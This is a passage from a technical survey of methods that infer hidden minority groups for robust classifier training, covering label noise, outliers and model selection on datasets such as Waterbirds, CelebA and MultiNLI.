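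The correlation between low divergence and high AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, depending on the dataset and training method. But the groupings fall mostly into two bands, with six at a divergence of 0.527 and eight between 0.113 and 0.189 after balancing. A high correlation therefore mainly reflects the difference between useful and useless groupings, and is weaker evidence of how much a small improvement in a clustering would help. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing every relevant attribute and its distribution in the test data, which Alloula and colleagues concede is rare in practice.

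### Clustering outputs early in training

Clustering a classifier's outputs instead of its features can reduce irrelevant variation, since a feature affects the outputs only to the extent that the classifier uses it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduced SPARE, which clusters outputs in the first few epochs of training.

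Their theory represents each input as the sum of a core feature $v_c$, which defines class $c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and random noise. The features are at right angles to one another. Early in training, a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model. Its output moves towards the correct class at a rate proportional to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\quad\text{from the core feature,}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\quad\text{from the spurious feature}$$

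Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with feature $v_s$ in class $c$ and in the other class $c'$. A negative value pushes the output towards the wrong class.

Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, with 950 on the matching background and 50 on the other, and every feature has length 1. The core feature adds 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 to the rate at which an image's output moves towards the correct class. The matching background adds (950 − 50)/2,000 = 0.45, and the other background subtracts 0.45. The rate is therefore 0.95 for majority images and 0.05 for minority images. The core feature adds the same amount for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the background.

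Pose contributes nothing to the output of this calculation, however strongly it affects the image. If 500 birds in each class face left, the difference between the counts is zero. This is a considerable advantage over clustering features, where pose could easily determine the split.

Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs of nearly all majority and minority examples are separable early in training if the majority is larger than the minority by enough to exceed the combined effect of the noise. A strong spurious feature makes the separation clearer. The proof assumes squared loss and large numbers of examples and hidden units relative to the number of input dimensions. In an experiment with coloured digits, a small convolutional network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch, and clustering the outputs separated the groups.

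A second theorem describes a slightly later stage. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is the size of its random variation divided by its strength. Let this ratio be $R_s$ for the spurious feature and $R_c$ for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the minorities are small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples. With labels of 1 and −1, this limit is 0.14 when $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$. It rises to 0.71 when $R_s$ is half of $R_c$, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the spurious feature dominates.

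### Slowly learned attributes

This dependence on noise suggests that output clustering will have more trouble with spurious attributes that vary in appearance. Joshi and colleagues tested this with two versions of SpuCoSun, their dataset of scenes with added objects. In the fast version, each class has one kind of object, so recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball. In the slow version, they contain a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. The images are otherwise the same, and networks still learn both kinds of spurious attribute faster than the scenes.

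The table gives worst-group accuracy and each method's distance from group balancing with true labels.

| Method | Slow version | Fast version | Distance from balancing, slow | Distance from balancing, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 21.9% | −40.6 | −42.5 |
| JTT | 55.8% | 63.5% | −14.1 | −0.9 |
| SPARE | 62.2% | 66.3% | −7.7 | +1.9 |
| EIIL | 65.9% | 64.4% | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| Group balancing, oracle labels | 69.9% | 64.4% | – | – |

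JTT did 7.7 points worse on the slow version and SPARE 4.1 points worse, although ERM and group balancing did better on it. These drops therefore probably understate the damage to group inference. Relative to group balancing, JTT lost about 13 points and SPARE almost 10. EIIL's accuracy was slightly higher on the slow version, but by less than the variation between its runs on the fast version, and it also fell further behind group balancing.

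Joshi and colleagues also measured how many minority examples each method mistook for majority ones. When the spurious attribute was slow to learn, the methods assigned a large fraction of minority examples to the majority group. This is probably because the network also uses the core feature from the start, so its early outputs and mistakes separate the groups less clearly.

The formula from Yang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of this effect's possible size. Suppose each background in the two-class example came in three equally common forms that share no features. Each form would appear in a third as many images, so its contribution would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. The rates would be 0.65 for the majority and 0.35 for the minority, a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.9. Different kinds of ball share features, so the real loss should be smaller. But when the gap is narrow, noise can push many minority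 examples into the majority cluster, where balancing gives them less weight than ordinary training would.

Joshi and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to tune how long the first network trained for JTT and SPARE, so the results on the slow version come from the best settings they tried. This tuning matters because training for longer would otherwise be an obvious remedy, as it would give the network more time to learn the spurious attribute.

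Features from another network avoid the timing problem but may emphasize the wrong variation. The BiT embeddings that greatly improved George on CelebA failed on U-MNIST, where the 8s did not form their own cluster.

Using a small number of group labels was more reliable on SpuCoSun. The method SSA trains a group predictor on the labelled validation set, then applies it to the training data. It reached 68.7% worst-group accuracy on the slow version, only 1.2 points below group balancing with true labels, and 66.0% on the fast version. Because SSA learns from group-labelled examples, it does not depend on a classifier learning the spurious attribute first.

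## Clusters that track difficulty or label errors

JTT and the standard version of George treat a high loss as a sign that an image belongs to a minority group, because the first model should make most of its mistakes on images where the shortcut fails.

Other images have high losses too. A photograph of a water bird on water may be too blurred for the model to detect either the bird or the water. A clear photograph of a land bird on land will have a high loss if someone labelled it a water bird. Zeng and colleagues point out that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from high losses. Methods for training on corrupted data ignore high-loss examples, while JTT repeats them. A compromise called DORO discards the examples with the highest losses and gives extra weight to the other high-loss ones, but it discards minority examples if their losses are the highest.

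### What the misclassified images teach

Suppose a training set has 2,000 land birds and 2,000 water birds, with 1,900 of each on the matching background and 100 on the other. Unlike the group label flips discussed earlier, flipping 5% of the class labels at random changes what the model learns to predict.

A model that uses only the background misclassifies 190 of the images labelled as water birds. Of these, 95 are correctly labelled water birds on land and 95 are mislabelled land birds on land. Counting only correctly labelled minority images as hits, the misclassified set has a precision of 50% and a recall of 95%. Precision depends on the flip rate in the same way as for flipped group labels. With a 5% minority, it is 84% at a flip rate of 1%, 32% at 10% and 17% at 20%. When class sizes are unequal, precision is lower for the smaller class. In the real Waterbirds training set, a 5% flip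 rate would give a misclassified set of about 175 mislabelled land birds and 53 correctly labelled water birds on land, for a precision of 23%.

All 190 misclassified images in the example show a land background, but only half show a water bird. Giving them extra weight therefore teaches the model to associate land with the water bird label, whichever bird is shown. A little extra weight helps by counteracting the shortcut, but too much reverses it. Among the water birds on water, 1,805 have the correct label and 95 have the wrong one, and JTT repeats the 95. Once each of them counts more than 19 times, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones, and the model that best fits the weighted data classifies water birds on water as land birds.

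A large network can avoid this by memorizing the mislabelled images, but then much of the extra weight goes into memorization. Blurred images cause less harm because their labels are correct. They mainly take weight away from the minority.

### Contamination tests from 2021 to 2023

Label errors can mislead Group DRO even when the groups are known. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. The same rule determined the true label in all three, but the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO trained only on that group, because its loss was always the highest.

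Even a classifier that applied the correct rule would have an expected loss of about 0.50 on labels with 20% random errors, and more training can't lower it. Group DRO could therefore focus on a group with such labels and give little weight to a clean minority group with a loss of 0.4. It would also put more weight on a cluster that happened to collect many label errors.

Their alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), gives more weight to a group if training on it would also reduce the loss on the other groups. Its worst-group test loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group DRO. On a similar task with handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% for CGD and 85.9% for Group DRO.

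*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) examines which examples JTT upweights when class labels contain errors. The paper's synthetic data has a core feature, a spurious feature, many noise features and some randomly flipped labels. JTT mainly upweighted the mislabelled examples, and its final model used the noise features to memorize them. With little extra weight on the minority examples, the model memorized them too and kept relying on the spurious feature.

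The proposed method, BR-DRO, has a second model, called the adversary, which chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example. The adversary sees only the example's label and the main model's features. In one version it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\tau)-\beta\|\theta_w\|^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\theta_w$ contains the adversary's parameters. The first term favours weight on examples with losses above the threshold. The penalty $\beta$ keeps the adversary simple, so that it can select "water birds on land" but not an arbitrary list of images. On the synthetic data, an adversary restricted to a few features upweighted only minority examples.

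BR-DRO also did much better than JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA with random label errors added, though the paper shows this only in charts. Without added errors, the two methods were about equal, at 86.3% and 86.6% on Waterbirds, so the difference probably comes from the errors. Among the 10% of images with the most weight, BR-DRO had higher minority precision than JTT late in training and similar recall.

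A simple rule can still select some label errors. A land bird on land with a water bird label has the same label and background as the minority, so a simple rule based on label and background selects both. If the features also distinguish the birds well, another simple rule, "labelled as a water bird but looks like a land bird", selects only the errors. The paper acknowledges that the method would lead the model to memorize noise if the adversary could separate mislabelled examples cleanly.

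Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, randomly flipped labels in MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation is the spurious attribute. They report that JTT did poorly even at a low noise rate. Their method, Q-Diversity, trains a group classifier and the final model together and mixes examples from different inferred groups. It outperformed both ERM and Group DRO under noise. Label noise explains only part of its lead over JTT. With clean labels and no group labels for validation, Q-Diversity already reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 64.4% for JTT.

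MultiNLI also has many hard examples with correct labels. ERM's average accuracy is about 82%. If JTT's first model had the same accuracy on the 206,175 training pairs, it would misclassify about 37,000 of them. The two small groups, entailment and neutral pairs with negation, contain only 3,513 pairs in total. Minority precision would therefore be below 10% even if the first model misclassified all 3,513 and no labels were flipped.

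Even a few label errors can matter when the minority group is tiny. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. It has five classes, and 99.5% of the images in each class share one background colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy at three rates of label noise, and ERM scored zero at all three.

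| Label noise | Group DRO, true groups | JTT | Group balancing, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| 0.01% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| 0.1% | 56.9% | 64.4% | 64.2% |

With 0.1% of labels wrong, every method scored at least 12 points lower. A mislabelled majority digit keeps its colour but moves to a new class, where that colour is rare, so it joins a minority group. At that noise rate, about one in six images in the minority groups would be mislabelled majority digits.

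JTT lost less accuracy than Group DRO, so methods based on misclassification are not always the most fragile. Joshi and colleagues explain that Group DRO raises the weight of the whole contaminated group, which teaches the model the wrong class for the mislabelled digits. This raises the loss on the majority group those digits came from, and Group DRO then raises that group's weight too. JTT's final network instead overfits the individual mislabelled images. They also describe group balancing as more robust to label noise, but its accuracy fell by 12.6 points, about the same as JTT's 12.0.

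JTT also did worse when the data were harder to learn but had no label errors. When Joshi and colleagues added noise to the features of 20% of the digits, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 69.0%, while group balancing stayed at 78.0%. In another test, they made colour harder to learn by scattering the coloured pixels over a wider area. JTT's average fell to 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 43.7 points, while ERM reached 86.4%. JTT's first network had not reliably learned the majority by any particular epoch, so its mistakes no longer identified the minority.

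### Separating outliers by their gradients

GRASP tries to separate minority examples from outliers (mislabelled or corrupted examples) by clustering their gradients. The loss measures only the size of the prediction error, but the gradient also depends on where the example lies in feature space. Minority images with similar features should therefore have similar gradients, while outliers should be scattered.

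The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ERM model and calculate the gradient of the loss for every training example.
2. Within each class, subtract the average gradient and compare the directions of the results. Because high-loss examples have long gradients, the average tends to lie between the majority and the minority.
3. Run DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. A point with enough neighbours within a chosen distance starts or extends a cluster, and points that no cluster reaches count as outliers.
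4. Discard the outliers and run Group DRO on the clusters.

The separation depends on outliers being rare as well as scattered. In the toy dataset used earlier, one class's minority had gradients near (0, 3.2), and the other class had a majority clump at (0, 3). A mislabelled point from that clump with an error of 0.9 would have a gradient near (0, 2.7), close to the minority's. With 5% of labels flipped, about five points from each clump would move, so DBSCAN can treat them as outliers if it requires more neighbours than that. If label errors were common, they could form dense clusters of their own.

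Zeng and colleagues tested this by flipping 5% of the labels in their synthetic data. In Waterbirds, they flipped 2% of the class labels, blurred 1% of the images, changed the colours of another 1% and reduced the number of colours in a further 1%. The table shows how closely the inferred groups matched the true ones, measured by ARI. FeaSP is the version of GRASP that clusters ordinary features.

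| Method | Synthetic, clean | Synthetic, contaminated | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| K-means on gradients | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| FeaSP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| George | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The synthetic results support the use of DBSCAN. K-means, which has to put every outlier in a cluster, scored 0.20 lower on the contaminated data than on the clean data, while GRASP scored 0.69 on both. That is barely above the 0.68 for leaving each class whole on the clean data, but GRASP's advantage is larger on the contaminated data, where leaving the labelled classes whole would score only 0.55 if flipped points keep their original group for scoring.

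The Waterbirds results are harder to trust. Four methods have clean and contaminated scores that match to four decimal places: GRASP, a version of GRASP with a different distance measure, FeaSP, and k-means on features. Changing about 5% of the examples should have altered at least some of these scores.

### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Another approach is to correct the class labels before looking for the minority. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) replaces each label with the most common label among the image's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. If all 15 neighbours belong to the same true class and 20% of their labels are wrong, the vote is wrong about 0.4% of the time. At 30% noise, this rises to 5%, so noisier labels require more neighbours.

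They combined label spreading with two methods that retrain a network's last layer, RAD (the basis of RAD-UW) and SELF. SELF keeps only the misclassified examples with the highest losses, balances their classes and retrains on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
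| SELF after label spreading | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Upweighting with true groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |

SELF's results are far below chance because the examples with the highest losses are mostly mislabelled, so it learns the classes the wrong way round. Making the first model more robust to label noise does not help, because its predictions then differ from more of the wrong labels, and the examples counted as its mistakes are mostly mislabelled majority images. An earlier method, END, instead selects examples by the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Its results stayed between 81.8% and 84.2% at every noise level, but were well behind those of the other methods on clean labels.

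Label spreading needs features that group images by class more than by background. If most neighbours of a water bird on land are land birds on land, the vote will replace its correct label with a wrong one. Stromberg and colleagues had to use fewer neighbours on the coloured digits, where some small clusters lie close to the opposite class. Conditions were favourable in all of these tests because the network that produced the features had been trained on clean labels.

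### Minority, hard and mislabelled examples in recent work

The loss can also stop distinguishing the groups altogether. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that networks trained on CelebA overfit the smallest group, blond men, with much higher accuracy on its training images than on its test images. Late in training, a training image of a blond man may therefore have as low a loss as one of a blond woman.

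*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons is critical for predicting minority training examples but has little influence on the majority. This shows where in the network memorization occurs, but it does not obviously separate minority examples from label errors. The paper treats both as atypical examples that a network can fit by memorizing them.

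Kumar's blurring test avoids the vanishing loss because it checks whether blurring an image changes a fully trained network's prediction. It would probably also flag many mislabelled images, because a network that has memorized a wrong label may depend on fine details that blurring removes.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) introduces POTER, which compares training images to trusted examples instead of relying on the model's mistakes. The trusted examples are validation images with correct class and group labels, and POTER uses them to build a reference set made up mostly or entirely of minority images. It then calculates how to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution with the smallest total squared distance between matched images' features, which come from a pretrained network. Only images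 with the same class label can match.

The calculation gives each training image a score $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. POTER's training weights are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ now controls how strongly the weights differ. A land bird on land with a water bird label is compared with real water birds on land. It has the right background but the wrong bird, so it should still be far from them and receive little weight. A typical water bird on water also receives little weight, because its background differs.

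On the original Waterbirds data, the published average weights imply an effective minority share of about 52% for land birds and 22% for water birds. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after random label flips. AFR is another last-layer method that gives more weight to examples with high losses.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0% | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
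| Group DRO, true groups | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| RAD after label spreading | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

At 30% noise on Waterbirds, RAD with label spreading scored 18 points lower here than in the original paper, probably because the label errors also affected the network that produced the features. Group DRO's decline shows that correct groups offer little protection when the class labels are wrong.

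Label spreading failed more severely when the errors were concentrated in the minority groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most of the images closest to a minority image have the wrong label, so the vote keeps the error. The overall noise rate would still look harmless, because only 144 images, or 3% of the training set, have wrong labels. At that share, POTER still reached 78.3% because its reference images had correct labels. Its advantage therefore depends on a clean validation set that covers the minority groups.

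### When hard examples deserve extra weight

Grouping examples by difficulty can be useful. POTER, for example, gives more weight to a water bird whose background contains both land and water than to one on open water. The image with the mixed background is labeled as part of the majority group, but it supports the shortcut less. Lowering its weight would improve minority precision but could make the model worse.

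Hard cases can also matter whether or not they match a known spurious attribute. For example, George's clusters of skin lesions that had needed a biopsy contained the cases a doctor would most want help with. A developer might reasonably accept lower average accuracy to make fewer errors on such cases.

This argument holds if the labels are correct, similar cases will occur in use, and the model can learn something from them that applies to new examples. The noisy group in the experiment by Piratla and colleagues does not meet the first condition. A photograph too blurred to show the bird does not meet the third, because giving it more weight cannot restore the missing information. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups may not show any benefit, so the developer would need a separate test set of hard cases with checked labels.

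Extra weight on hard examples can also fail to improve results on an unfamiliar test set. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports results on FMoW, a land-use task with training satellite images from before 2013 and test images from later years. CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of examples with the highest losses, reached 31.0% accuracy on the worst region, compared with 32.4% for ERM. The better version of BR-DRO reached 32.3%, so restricting the weights to simple groups avoided most of the drop in accuracy but did not improve on ERM.

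## Choosing a model with inferred validation groups

Cluster errors can also lower worst-group accuracy after training, when a developer chooses which model to keep. The candidates may be models trained with different settings, or checkpoints of one model saved at different points in training. The developer usually keeps the candidate with the best score on validation data. Without true group labels, that score also has to be computed from clusters, as George's worst-cluster accuracy is.

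A cluster's accuracy, like its loss, is a weighted average over the true groups inside it. If the cluster has minority precision $p$, and a model's accuracy is $a_C$ on the whole cluster, $a_M$ on its minority images and $a_A$ on its majority images, then

$$a_C-a_M=(1-p)(a_A-a_M)$$

The score therefore overstates minority accuracy whenever the model is more accurate on the majority, and the error is largest for models with the widest gap between the two. The table shows this for two hypothetical models under the broad split, in which minority images make up a third of the smaller cluster. It assumes that each model's accuracy on a true group is the same in both clusters.

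| Model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Worst-cluster accuracy, 5% minority | Worst-cluster accuracy, 50% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 98% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
| B | 75% | 88% | 83.7% | 76.2% |

If the minority makes up 5% of the validation class, as in training, model A has the higher worst-cluster accuracy, although its minority accuracy is 15 points lower. One point of majority accuracy counts as much as two points of minority accuracy. With the 14% precision of George's standard cluster for blond men, it would count as much as six points.

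The last column uses a validation class with equal numbers of minority and majority images. The smaller cluster still contains 94% of the minority and 10% of the majority, but 90% of its images now come from the minority, so model B scores better. The same clustering rule can therefore lead to a good or bad choice of model, depending on the make-up of the validation set.

### Worst-cluster accuracy in George

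Sohoni and colleagues compared accuracy on the worst cluster with accuracy on the worst true group in the test data.

| Dataset and clusters | Model | Worst cluster | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds | George | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA, standard features | ERM | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA, standard features | George | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| CelebA, BiT features | ERM | 33.9% | 40.3% |
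| CelebA, BiT features | George | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| U-MNIST | ERM | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| U-MNIST | George | 93.5% | 95.7% |

For ERM, worst-cluster accuracy overestimated worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and by 16.4 points on CelebA with standard features. It was still a much better warning than average accuracy, which was above 95% on both datasets. On U-MNIST, worst-cluster accuracy was too low because the small cluster of barred 7s was harder for the model than any whole digit.

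Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a developer can estimate George's benefit by comparing its worst-cluster accuracy with that of ERM. This works on CelebA with standard features, where George's gain is 14.1 points when measured on the clusters and 13.4 on the true groups. On Waterbirds, the gain is only 1.5 points on the clusters but 12.9 on the true groups. The equation above suggests that this happened because George narrowed the gap between the groups, so the clusters overstated its accuracy less than they overstated ERM's. A developer who saw only the cluster scores might have decided that George was not worth the 1.6-point drop in average accuracy.

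### Losses from selection and from training

To separate the effect of selection from that of training, Sohoni and colleagues also chose checkpoints by accuracy on the true validation groups. In a further test, they removed George's standard reweighting, which gives minority images in the balanced Waterbirds validation set less weight to match their frequency in training. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy with and without this reweighting.

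| Training | Checkpoint chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average accuracy | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% |
| ERM | True groups | 68.8% | 46.3% | 94.5% |
| George | Worst cluster | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% |
| George | Worst cluster, no reweighting | 83.3% | – | 95.7% |
| George | True groups | 83.8% | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Group DRO, oracle labels | – | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

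On Waterbirds, George was 14.5 points behind the oracle. Using true groups to choose the checkpoint recovered 7.6 of these points, so about half of the gap came from model selection and half from training. On CelebA, the same change recovered only 1.2 of 35.6 points, so almost all of the gap came from training.

Removing the reweighting on Waterbirds worked about as well as using true groups, since the difference between 83.3% and 83.8% is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. This fits the example of models A and B, where a balanced validation class corrects the choice of model. But a developer who validates on part of a skewed training set would not have this advantage.

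How much of the lost robustness is due to selection rather than training depends on the candidate checkpoints. A selection rule can only choose among the checkpoints that training produced, and on CelebA none of George's checkpoints seems to have been much better than the one it chose. If better clusters had produced some good checkpoints, a poor selection rule could have lost much more robustness. The experiment also covers only the choice of checkpoint. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, George used training settings that Sagawa and colleagues had published for Group DRO with true groups, so choosing those settings without group labels might have lost more robustness.

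In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, using true validation groups closed 46% of George's gap to the oracle and 23% of GRASP's. These figures reflect more than model selection, because the true groups also helped to choose the clustering settings and so changed the groups used in training.

Using true validation groups did not change GRASP's worst-group accuracy on the synthetic data (80.0%) or COMPAS (47.4%). George improved from 53.3% to 66.7% on the synthetic data, probably a difference of two test examples, and from 44.2% to 46.6% on COMPAS. Zeng and colleagues argue that GRASP can do without true validation groups because the groups it infers match them well. But EIIL, whose groups had an ARI close to zero, gained only 0.1 points from true validation groups on Waterbirds and nothing on the other two datasets. True labels may help little when all the candidate models are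 about equally good or, as with EIIL's 5.9% on COMPAS, equally bad.

### Ranking models with noisy groups

An inaccurate score is still useful if it ranks the candidate models correctly. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023) rely on this idea in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*. Their method, Antigone, trains an ERM model and splits the validation images into a disadvantaged group, which the model misclassifies, and an advantaged group, which it classifies correctly. A developer can then use these groups to choose settings for another method, such as JTT.

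Let $\alpha$ be the share of minority images in a class's inferred majority group and $\beta$ the share of majority images in its inferred minority group. The theory assumes that the misplaced images are a random sample of the true group they come from. A model's accuracy is then $(1-\alpha)a_A+\alpha a_M$ on the inferred majority and $\beta a_A+(1-\beta)a_M$ on the inferred minority. Subtracting the second from the first gives

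$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)(a_A-a_M)$$

The factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ depends only on the groups, so it shrinks every model's gap in the same proportion. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1 and there is enough validation data, the model with the smallest measured gap also has the smallest true gap. Veldanda and colleagues take this result from earlier work on two measures of fairness. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts the positive class, here blond hair. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups in accuracy on examples in that class.

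For the broad split, the factor is 0.33, which shrinks model A's gap from 38 points to 12.5 and model B's from 13 to 4.3. Model B therefore has the smaller measured gap, although model A had the higher worst-cluster accuracy.

However, a small gap does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, since a model that gets half of each group right has no gap. Veldanda and colleagues therefore compare models only within narrow bands of average accuracy. If two models have the same average accuracy on a class, the one with the smaller gap has the higher minority accuracy. Under the random-error assumption, it also has the higher accuracy on the inferred minority, provided that group's precision is above the minority's share of the class. This comparison doesn't apply to models A and B because their average accuracies differ (96.1% and 87.4%).

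Antigone also chooses its own ERM model without group labels. It averages the pixels of the images in each inferred group and picks the model whose two average images are farthest apart. Under the same assumption, this distance is proportional to $1-\alpha-\beta$, so the largest distance corresponds to the least noise. Across 900 combinations of settings on Waterbirds, the correlation between the distance and $1-\alpha-\beta$ was 0.90 for water birds and 0.95 for land birds.

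### When the errors are not random

The random-error assumption fails when group labels come from a model's mistakes, because the majority images in the inferred minority are then unusually hard. Another model may misclassify the same images or different ones. Model A gets 19 of the 950 majority images in the example class wrong. Its accuracy on the smaller cluster would be 73% if all 19 were in that cluster and 87% if none were. Two models with identical accuracy on both true groups could therefore differ by 14 points on the smaller cluster. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim that Antigone has the theory's guarantee.

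They tested Antigone by choosing settings for JTT with either inferred or true validation groups. The table gives the results on CelebA.

| Average validation accuracy | Worst group, inferred | Worst group, true | Equal opportunity gap, inferred | Equal opportunity gap, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94–95% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 30.1 points | 30.4 points |
| 93–94% | 62.6% | 67.9% | 26.4 points | 22.7 points |
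| 92–93% | 68.1% | 72.5% | 20.2 points | 16.9 points |
| 91–92% | 63.2% | 77.3% | 16.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 90–91% | 63.1% | 78.6% | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |

ERM's worst-group accuracy was 38.7%, so the inferred groups were clearly useful. But accuracy was 3 to 16 points lower with them than with true groups, and the loss was largest in the bands that contained the best models. For the demographic parity gap, the results with inferred and true groups never differed by more than 0.1 points.

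Part of the loss probably comes from errors that are not random. Veldanda and colleagues repeated the test with artificial group labels whose errors were random, exactly as the theory assumes. The best worst-group accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 66.7% for Antigone, but still below the 78.6% reached with true groups in the main experiment. Random errors can also lead to the wrong choice, because the theory guarantees that they preserve the ranking of models by gap, but not by worst-group accuracy.

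On Waterbirds, the loss from using inferred groups was at most 1.5 points in any band. Its balanced validation set again seems to have helped. About 96% of the images in the inferred minority groups belonged there, compared with 36% for blond men in CelebA. The loss also depends on the method being tuned. With the last-layer method AFR, inferred groups gave 81% on CelebA and true groups gave 82%.

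Antigone also improved George's results, from 60.4% to 62.5% on CelebA and from 49.2% to 57.7% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds comparison is weak evidence, because Sohoni and colleagues reached 76.2% with George alone.

### The cost of choosing settings

Poor model selection can cancel the benefit of good groups. In the benchmark by Joshi and colleagues, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy, even though they all came from ranges considered reasonable for the method. The gap was even larger on the datasets with more groups or classes.

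To compare methods at their best, Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method. They reran the three combinations with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, with three random seeds each, and reported the best average. On UrbanCars, this search improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average, and by as much as 37%, over other researchers' published results for the same methods.

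This search used true validation groups, but mixed clusters could probably still rule out the worst settings. With the broad split, a model with 20% accuracy on the minority and 98% on the majority would score 72% on the smaller cluster, well below models A and B. Mixed clusters are much less reliable for choosing between reasonably good models.

The search also takes a lot of compute for methods that infer groups, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups, training a robust model on them and measuring that model's worst-group accuracy. Joshi and colleagues propose scoring the inferred groups directly. This would avoid most of the roughly hundredfold extra compute, because only the best-scoring groups would need a robust model. The proposal relies on the correlation between group inference accuracy and worst-group accuracy.

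This saves computation but still needs a validation set with true group labels. A small set may not be enough to choose between similar models. If a model is 80% accurate on blond men, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points on the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, and about 9 points on a sample of 20. Finding even 20 would mean labelling about 350 randomly chosen portraits of blond people.
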